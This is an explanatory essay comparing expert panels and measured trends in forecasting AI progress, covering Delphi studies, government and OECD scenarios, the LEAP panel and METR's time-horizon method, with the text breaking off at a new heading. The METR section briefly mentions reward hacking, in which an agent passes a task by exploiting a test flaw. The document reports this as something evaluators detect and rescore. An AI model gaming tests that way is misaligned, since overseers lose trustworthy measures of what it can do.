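# Is rapid AI progress predictable, and is it hazardous? Expert panels and measured trends compared

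## What it means to call AI progress predictable or hazardous

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict how capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems will become, how soon, and how this will affect the rest of society. Governments take an interest because laws, power grids and school curricula take years to change, and the best AI systems can improve a great deal in that time. In this field, capability means what an AI system can do when tested under stated conditions. It is separate from use, since a hospital may leave a very capable system switched off.

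Forecasters mostly use one of two methods. Some ask a panel, a group of people whose judgements an organiser collects by a set procedure. Others project a trend by measuring capability at several dates, fitting a curve to the measurements and extending it forward. Forecasters disagree about how far either method can be trusted. People often confuse that dispute with the one about whether rapid progress is dangerous, but answering one question doesn't answer the other.

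### Panels and trends

In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues when machines would reach various milestones (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The pooled answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a forecast, meaning a dated claim about the future with a number or probability, which someone can later score.

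Panels also produce foresight, which explores several possible futures, usually without giving probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which British officials developed with outside experts, describes five futures. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The officials describe the scenarios as tools for testing policy and decline to say how likely each one is. Nobody will therefore be able to judge the scenarios right or wrong in 2030, but a minister could fairly ask whether a policy that held up in all five also worked in practice.

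The best-known trend comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks, estimates how long skilled people need for each, and calculates the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. In METR's original data, this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) extended a similar trend, for an 80% success rate, in the second International AI Safety Report, written for governments. They wrote that if the doubling continued, AI systems could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030.

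The two kinds of work treat the pace of progress differently. The Government Office for Science lists it as one of six "critical uncertainties" and varies it from scenario to scenario. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, similarly varies it across four scenarios that range from a stall to an acceleration. METR's staff instead try to measure the pace.

### Benchmarks and doubling times

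Measuring AI progress requires a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A simple one might have 100 programming problems and a program that checks the answers. If one system solves 40 and its successor solves 70, the successor is better at those problems under those conditions, but the scores don't measure how much better it is at a programmer's job.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Suppose an AI system can handle one-hour tasks and the doubling time is seven months. Its successors would handle two-hour tasks after seven months, four-hour tasks after 14, eight-hour tasks after 21 and 16-hour tasks after 28. If task length instead grew by one hour every seven months, it would reach only five hours after 28 months. In general, a starting length L₀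 with doubling time d grows to L₀ × 2^(t/d) after a time t.

Because d is in the exponent, a small error in d produces a large error in the predicted task length. If the doubling time is four months, task length doubles seven times in the same 28 months, and the one-hour task becomes 128 hours, more than three working weeks. Measured doubling times differ by about as much. The Government Office for Science estimates that leading models could complete software tasks of roughly four minutes about half the time in March 2024, and tasks of 12 hours in February 2026. That 180-fold rise is seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or one about every three months, compared with METR's seven months for the longer period. Two measurements are weak evidence for a trend, and METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

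### Four things a person might predict

Calling AI progress "predictable" means little without specifying which part of it. Forecasters try to predict four different things: the overall rate of growth, when AI will gain a specific ability, the state of AI decades ahead, and its effects on society.

The overall rate is how fast some broad measure of capability rises. It has the best record of the four, but it has recently surprised people. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four such measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. In November, METR published an investigation inside the AI developer Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate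 very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have correctly predicted continued improvement but underestimated its speed.

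Predicting when AI will gain a specific ability is harder. One example is solving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has a $1 million prize. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing problems of that class. On Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, 21 members forecast in November 2025 that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved in December 2059, on a companion question to isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

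On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. One early result does not discredit a forecasting method, since a forecast that gives an event a 50% chance by a certain date allows for it to happen sooner. But trend projection would not have done better here, because a doubling time of seven months, or of three, does not indicate which theorem will be proved or in which month.

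Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question defines the ability. In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), forecasters had to predict when an AI working alone would produce a solution that was published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 the median of 17 forecasts was December 2035. A proof that a mathematician and an AI produced together would not count, however impressive it was.

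Forecasts of AI decades ahead can't yet be checked against outcomes, only for consistency, and they are not very consistent. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the pooled forecast for when machines would be able to do all tasks better and more cheaply than people was 2047. For all occupations it was 2116, some 70 years later, although an occupation is hard to describe except as a set of tasks. A survey one year earlier had put the date for all tasks at 2060. Bengio and colleagues also regard the years after 2030 as harder to forecast. Data, chips, money and energy may run short by then, or researchers may find ways around the shortage, and nobody knows which will matter more.

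AI's effects on society depend not only on capability but also on who buys the systems, what regulators permit, and how workers and criminals respond. Grace and colleagues excluded these other factors from their questions, telling respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Bengio and colleagues argue that real-world impacts would remain highly uncertain even if benchmark scores were easy to predict. They cite a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks while the programmers believed they were working faster. Medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely.

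METR also cautions that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, because its tasks are mostly software tasks and resemble work a newcomer could do without background knowledge, and because most real work lacks a clear test of success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own staff's work to argue that the length of real tasks AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, but METR's caveats would lead one to expect this kind of gap.

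So a good record of forecasting one target is little evidence of skill with another. Someone who forecast the overall rate correctly could still have predicted the Riemann proof for 2059. Conversely, an economist might be right about employment in 2030 because hospitals and law firms change slowly, while knowing almost nothing about what AI systems can do.

### Hazard and risk

Disaster planners have settled terms for danger that apply fairly well to AI. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure means the people, buildings and other assets in the hazard's way. Vulnerability is whatever makes them more likely to be harmed when the hazard reaches them, such as poor construction. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*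 (2015) treats risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

The simplest such function is multiplication. Suppose 1,000 houses stand on a flood plain, the chance of a flood is 1% each year, and a flood destroys a fifth of the value of every house. The expected annual loss is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.2, or the value of two houses. If the owners raise their houses on stilts, so that a flood destroys only a twentieth of the value, the expected loss falls to half a house a year. If everyone moves to higher ground, it falls to zero, even though the river floods as often as before. Stilts and levees are safeguards, measures that people put between a hazard and the harm it could do.

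If an AI system is good at finding flaws in software, that ability is a hazard in the wrong hands. The exposure is all the computers that run flawed software, and the vulnerability depends on how slowly their owners install fixes. Safeguards include limiting who may use the system and monitoring what they ask it to do. The system could pose a large risk one year and a modest risk the next, even if its ability doesn't change.

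In AI policy, the OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI hazard" as an event in which the development or use of AI is potentially harmful, and an "AI incident" as one in which the harm has happened. The wider definition from disaster planning is more useful here because it includes processes as well as events, so a rate of progress can in principle be a hazard. Showing that it is one requires explaining how speed itself, as distinct from the abilities that progress brings, would lead to harm.

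### Predictable things can be dangerous, and surprises can be harmless

An event is predictable to the extent that people know about it beforehand, and hazardous to the extent that it could harm them. Everyday events can be predictable, hazardous, both or neither.

| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable** | A flood that forecasters see coming days ahead | Tomorrow's sunrise |
| **Unpredictable** | An earthquake | The winning numbers in a lottery |

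Both predictable and abrupt progress in AI can be either hazardous or harmless. METR's tasks include cybersecurity work, so a smooth trend could let people foresee years ahead that AI systems will get better at breaking into computers, but foreseeing the break-ins would not make them less harmful. A chess program that already beats every human and improves on schedule is not a threat to anyone. Bengio and colleagues describe how models became abruptly better at adding large numbers once users told them to work step by step, which did no harm. An equally abrupt gain in the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be very serious. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models could give a novice this kind of help.

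Predictability still affects risk indirectly. A flood warning reduces people's exposure by giving them time to leave, although it does not lower the water and helps only if they act on it. Preparing for a hazard does not always require knowing when it will happen. Engineers cannot predict when the next earthquake will strike a city, but they still design buildings to withstand it.

### When nobody can state the odds

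Those engineers have an advantage because they can use records to estimate how often strong earthquakes hit a region. Confusingly, decision theorists also use the word "risk" for any situation like this, where people know the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each. Rolling dice fits this definition exactly, and car insurance fits it closely.

According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, deep uncertainty exists when experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, which model describes the system, what probabilities to use, or how to value the possible results. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel consider such uncertainties more important, and harder to handle, than those that probabilities can describe. The Government Office for Science adds that under deep uncertainty even the range of possibilities is unknown, so it does not present its five futures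 as a complete list. Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Deep) Uncertainty* mentions another source, the actions people take over time in response to what they failed to foresee. Governments and AI companies also react to forecasts, and may make them wrong by doing so.

Some aspects of AI progress are more predictable than others. Forecasters can use past measurements to estimate how much a benchmark score will grow over the next year and give a rough range of error, even if that range is wide. Specialists disagree about how to model the effects of AI on work or war in 2045, as well as how probable those effects are, and some of what happens will probably be something nobody anticipated.

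We therefore ask how well panels and measured trends can predict each of the four targets and, separately, whether the speed of AI progress itself adds to the harm that people may suffer.

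## How expert panels form judgements about AI

The people who run an expert panel decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers into one result. These decisions limit what the panel can find out.

### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method collects experts' judgements through anonymous questionnaires over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous one. After each round, the organisers tell participants how the group answered and why, and everyone may then revise their answers. Suppose nine of ten engineers expect a new type of battery in 2035 and the tenth says 2028, because she knows of a factory already under construction. When the others read her reason, some may move towards 2028. If none do, the organisers learn that the engineers still disagree after sharing their reasons.

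A classic Delphi study aims for a forecast or a consensus. In 1970 Murray Turoff described a variant, the policy Delphi, which maps disagreements over questions that have no single correct answer. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a policy Delphi to study how Europe should govern AI. In April 2024 they invited 203 people with a record in digital or AI policy, from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Of these, 29 (one in seven) took part; 22 answered the first questionnaire, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both.

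The first questionnaire had 18 items. Eight gave a statement about the future, and participants rated how likely and how desirable it was on five-point scales. In others, participants ranked issues, and nearly every item had space for reasons. The second questionnaire focused on how important or advisable particular policies were. The team measured consensus by adding the shares of answers at two points on the scale, usually adjacent ones such as "likely" and "very likely". A total above 80% counted as high consensus, above 70% as medium and above 60% as low.

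By this measure, participants had high consensus that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, with 81% thinking this likely or very likely. Some 86% wanted strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% expected them. Participants ranked money and staff for enforcement first among ways to keep the EU's AI Act useful as the technology changes. They ranked regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, last.

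With so few respondents, a single answer can change a label. Eighteen of 22 respondents made up the consensus on pace, and it would have dropped from high to medium if one of them had chosen the middle of the scale. The rule can also count neutral answers as agreement. Ojanen and colleagues report a high consensus of "neutral to unlikely" on whether governments would soon severely restrict large AI models, but half of the respondents counted in that consensus had chosen the neutral answer. Four in five respondents to the second questionnaire opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, but only one respondent came from industry, and the team acknowledges that this mix may have favoured formal regulation.

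The study also left out most of the feedback that distinguishes a Delphi from an ordinary survey. The second questionnaire mentioned only general findings from the first, asked different questions and included seven new people. The team wanted a wide range of views more than a consensus, which is a reasonable aim for a policy Delphi. But participants could not change their answers after reading the group's reasons, so the results are closer to two opinion surveys than to a judgement tested by criticism. They also provide little evidence of how fast AI will improve, since a participant could expect governments to fall behind either because AI will improve quickly or because the AI Act took years to draft.

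### Building scenarios

The Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts to build its first AI scenarios in 2023. It began by identifying five important and highly uncertain factors: how capable AI would become, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would adopt it, and how countries would treat one another. For each factor, it described two plausible extremes for 2030.

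Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. To reduce the number, the officials used morphological analysis, in which they compared every outcome with every other and discarded combinations that made no sense. For example, if analysts decide that AI cannot both remain weak and spread into every part of the economy, they eliminate eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties could each still go either way (2³ = 8). The officials kept 13 combinations, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

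The experts voted for a varied set of scenarios, so the number of scenarios of a given kind does not indicate how probable that kind is. For example, one of the five current scenarios features runaway progress, but this does not mean that runaway progress has a one in five chance of happening.

When the Government Office for Science revised the scenarios in June 2026, it rewrote the evidence and separated job losses from adoption, bringing the number of uncertainties to six. It also added a more hopeful scenario, "Augmented Growth", to balance risks and opportunities. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 for capability but lead to different levels of danger, which a forecast of capability alone would not show. In Slow Burn, defences mostly keep up with attackers, and security scores 4. In Open Frontier, models that anyone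 can download come close to the best private ones, malicious use spreads, and security scores 2.

The results depend on where the officials set the extremes. Even a capability score of 1 means AI systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, so none of the five scenarios covers a complete stall. The report presents continued growth in AI capabilities as a key finding, but all five scenarios assume it. The officials also generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely used, although they note that law, cost or public distrust could prevent this.

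### The OECD's four paths

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) built scenarios for the OECD around the pace of progress alone. They interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics from four continents, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked what the best AI systems would reliably do in 2030, what they would still fail at, and when, if ever, AI would surpass people at most tasks with little human input. They also drew on published research and measured trends. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, a wider body, then reviewed the scenarios.

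An annex to the paper illustrates the four scenarios by projecting the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete 26-minute tasks at that success rate, and this task length had been doubling about every seven months. The last column of the table applies each scenario's assumption to those two figures over 54 months, roughly from the end of 2025 to mid-2030.

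| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | Assumption about task length | Length after 54 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Many tasks that take people hours, with substantial human support | It doubles once more, then stops growing | 52 minutes |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | About 10 hours |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month | It keeps doubling every seven months | About 90 hours |
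| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Beyond the OECD's limit |

Hobbs and colleagues stop the projections at 43,830 minutes, which they describe as roughly a month, because they doubt that the measure means much beyond that. This is a calendar month counted day and night, so someone working 40 hours a week would need more than four months to work that long.

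The accelerating path depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before, a figure nobody has measured. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it, then n doublings take d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months. With d = 7 and r = 0.9, any number of doublings takes less than 70 months. Task length would therefore become infinite in under six years, so the formula must fail before then. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary. They calculate that 30% would bring the accelerating scenario forward to 2027, while 3% would delay it to 2034.

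### Plausible, but how likely?

The OECD team concludes that the evidence is too weak to discount any of the four scenarios, and it gives none of them a probability. Anyone who is certain that AI will or won't match humans by 2030 therefore has to explain why well-informed specialists disagree.

For many decisions, it isn't enough to know that acceleration is plausible. Suppose a precaution costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of damage if progress accelerated. It is worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. An official who knows only that acceleration is plausible cannot tell whether to buy it, because "plausible" could describe a 3% chance or a 40% chance.

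When Hobbs and colleagues interviewed the experts about the level of performance they expected in 2030, the answers matched the slowing and continuing scenarios. All the experts considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, but only some included a halt in progress, and only some included AI that surpasses people. Others doubted that AI would match human abilities even over decades. The paper reports these answers in its later pages. The executive summary says only that the experts' views agreed with the paper's assessment and that they had little confidence in their predictions, so a minister who read only the summary would not learn which scenarios the experts thought most likely.

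People who practise foresight reply that scenarios serve a different purpose. The Government Office for Science argues that more data and calculation cannot remove deep uncertainty, and that scenarios help officials question their assumptions and see where a policy would fail. It leaves new British government policy out of all five of its scenarios so that departments can test their own proposals against them.

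There is also a technical reason for leaving out the odds. Probabilities add up to 100% only when the outcomes don't overlap and cover every possibility, and neither organisation's scenarios meet that condition. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, which would belong partly to one scenario and partly to another.

This is a good reason not to put percentages on these particular scenarios, but percentages could still be useful for narrower questions. The OECD team could have asked each expert how likely AI was to complete week-long software tasks by 2030, which will either happen or not. Nine answers would have given a rough estimate at best, and a government might have trusted it too much, but experts with little confidence could have shown that by giving a wide range. In concluding that "all are plausible", the OECD team therefore claimed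 only that the evidence can't exclude any of the scenarios, and declined to say how likely each one is. A government can use that conclusion to test whether a policy would hold up in each scenario, but not to decide how much to spend on it.

### A panel that forecasts repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts for numerical forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its panel, known as LEAP, which has answered a series of surveys since June 2025. The institute looked for experts whom governments would be likely to consult: highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, staff of leading AI companies and researchers at policy organisations. 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. The institute also recruits members of the public and superforecasters, who are selected for high accuracy in earlier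 forecasting tournaments.

People with strong opinions about AI may be more likely to accept an invitation to join a panel. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, compared with 14% of those invited. The organisers counted work on AI safety as such a tie. To correct the imbalance, they gave these respondents less weight and made similar adjustments for age, experience, employer and other characteristics until the panel resembled the list of people invited. If effective altruism had been the only imbalance, each of those respondents would have had a weight of one half. The weighting hardly changed the results, which is reassuring, but it can correct only for characteristics that the organisers recorded.

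Each question comes with background information, and most have an exact rule for deciding the outcome. To forecast a quantity, panellists give three figures that they believe the true value has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance, respectively, of falling below. They also write down their reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

The institute ties rewards to a proper scoring rule, under which people do best by stating what they really believe. Under one such rule, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they say 90% to sound confident, the expected penalty rises to 0.25.

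For most questions, the team reports the median answer in each group, so a few extreme guesses have little effect. In 2025 the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. The survey had shown panellists a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of a study whose later version implied about 4%. Panellists who adjusted upwards from 2% may therefore have made forecasts that were too low.

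Experts can disagree widely even when a panel's forecast is reported as a single median. Murphy and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it above 81% and another quarter below 30%. Across the questions that allowed panellists to express uncertainty, about half the variation came from individual experts' uncertainty and half from differences between experts.

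By surveying the same people again, the Forecasting Research Institute can see whether they change their minds. In spring 2026 it repeated a question about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. New members could not have caused the change. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that, in the meantime, AI had beaten most panellists' short-term expectations on benchmarks.

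The panel's numerical forecasts can also be compared with the OECD's scenarios. In the spring survey, the median expert gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave even odds for 2028. On the OECD's assumptions, AI reaches eight hours in the second half of 2029 if progress slows and in the first half of 2028 if it continues. The panel's median forecasts were thus close to the two scenarios that the OECD's interviewees expected. During the survey, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, more than three times the 52 minutes at which the OECD's stalled path levels off. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than in that scenario.

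The Forecasting Research Institute sometimes asks experts to forecast outcomes under different scenarios. In its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Experts can give such forecasts without agreeing on which pace is more likely.

### Forecasting the panel's own opinion

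Official statistics can't settle some questions about AI. For several of these, the institute asks panellists to predict what the panel itself will later say. One survey question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the scenario that best matched AI progress. The "rapid" scenario resembles what some heads of AI companies predict. The average expert's answer was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported in the white paper of November 2025 as a 23% chance that progress by 2030 would best match that scenario.

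Yarrow Bouchard, a member of an online forum, noticed the discrepancy. The blogger titotal then showed, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, that the survey, a footnote and the main text described three different quantities. The survey asked for the share of panellists who would choose "rapid", the footnote described the chance that they would choose it, and the main text gave the chance that progress would be rapid.

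Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. She thinks that 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that 20% would choose it even if it didn't. On average, she should expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of panellists to choose "rapid". The institute scored this question by squared error, so that average is her best answer. If it had used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

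We can also work backwards from an expert's answer to her own belief. If another expert made the same assumptions about the panel and answered 23%, she would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. But someone who misread the question and gave her own probability might also have answered 23%. One superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, said he had misread the question, which ran to three and a half pages including its descriptions of the scenarios.

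The institute asked for predictions of the panel's vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the organisers can count the votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that the method separates a stubborn person's opinion from that person's prediction of what others will think. titotal replied that one number can't separate them. Someone could answer 50% because they trust the panel and think rapid progress has an even chance, or because they think the panel will vote at random. He suggested asking directly for the probability of rapid progress and adding a separate question that the institute could score.

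The team corrected the white paper and its announcement of the panel, *Introducing LEAP*. Both now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The new wording describes the survey accurately, but which question each respondent had in mind is still unknown, so the 23% is poor evidence of what experts believe about rapid progress. Karger objected that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. The error affected one of 18 questions, and others, such as how much electricity AI will use, do not depend on the panel's later opinion.

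Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the "slow" one included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, whereas forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Murphy and colleagues described the same scenario as a plateau close to current capabilities. The question, like the British scenarios, had no separate option for a complete stall, so a panellist who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario could still only predict votes for "slow".

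### When the panel expects AGI

In the survey of April and May 2026, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. The question again depended on the panel's later opinion, but this time panellists gave the probability that more than 50% of LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect that agreement, assuming it happened.

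The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee", judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same report gives a different definition, under which AI must beat the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost.

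The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These dates assume that the panel reaches agreement this century. An expert who held the median views would give a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 60% chance by 2065. The chance would reach 50% sometime in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date.

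Grace and colleagues' survey and LEAP's superforecasters both gave a date of 2047, but for different milestones. The survey's milestone was machines doing every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people, and respondents were not asked to assume that this would ever happen. LEAP's milestone excludes physical work, allows the AI to cost five times as much as a person, and is met only once most of the panel is convinced that such AI exists.

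## How growth in AI capability is measured

LEAP's panellists had to predict when their colleagues would agree that AGI exists. Researchers who measure trends can use benchmark results instead, but a single benchmark seldom stays useful for long. When it is new, most AI systems may score close to 0%. Within a few years, or even months, the best systems score close to 100%, and the benchmark can no longer show which of them is better.

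To follow progress over a longer period, researchers need a scale that covers both weak and strong systems. METR measures tasks by the hours of human work they take. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a capability index. Developers also track pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts unseen text, but a lower loss does not directly show which tasks the finished model can do.

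### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate. METR measures task length by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.

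For most tasks, METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If two people take an hour each and a third takes eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary mean is three hours and 20 minutes. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.

Next, an AI agent attempts every task, usually six times. METR's staff check for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting a flaw in the test, and rescore those attempts. They then fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

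p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes people time t. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the results. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by β.

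The same curve gives the 80% horizon. The log-odds of 80% are ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, so we need β(log₂ h − log₂ t) = 1.39. Solving for t gives:

t₈₀ = h × 2^(−1.39/β)

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes. These are about 2.5 doublings apart, so β was about 0.56. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because success falls gradually with task length. Some short tasks are hard for an AI agent and some long ones are easy, so the agent reaches an 80% success rate only on much shorter tasks. If β were 3, success would fall steeply around the 50% horizon, and GPT-5's 80% horizon would be about 100 minutes. As long as β stays the same from one model to the next, the 80% horizon is a constant fraction of the 50% horizon and both have the same doubling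 time. METR has found that the two grow at very similar rates.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people, though it is often taken to mean that an AI agent can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

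### Running out of difficult tasks

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The doubling time for AI time horizons since 2019 hardly changed, at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Some articles say that time horizons double every seven months and others say every four because they start from different years.

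In February, METR acknowledged that the best models could already do nearly all of the new tasks, and it estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Those bounds are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that there are few of the longest tasks and that the times humans need for them are more often guesses. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder.

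The intervals are wide because most of METR's tasks were easy for the best models by 2026, and easy tasks provide little information about the horizon. The information from one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. This is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and falls to about 0.02, roughly a thirteenth as much, when p is 98%. Running the easy tasks hundreds more times would therefore have narrowed the intervals very little.

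The estimates also became more sensitive to the statistical method. In March, METR corrected an error in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting the curve. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less.

Adding longer tasks could remedy this, but it takes a lot of work. A commenter on the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* replied that researchers had already spent several years of working time collecting an incomplete set of human completion times. For a week-long task, someone has to design it and skilled people then have to spend a week on it, and a new model may be able to do the task by the time they finish.

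METR eventually added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published revised measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

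The revision also included work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed these tests and said the poor results didn't surprise him. METR had already used the argument-scoring task in September, as one of five difficult tasks it gave Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release.

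### Are the tasks and the timings realistic?

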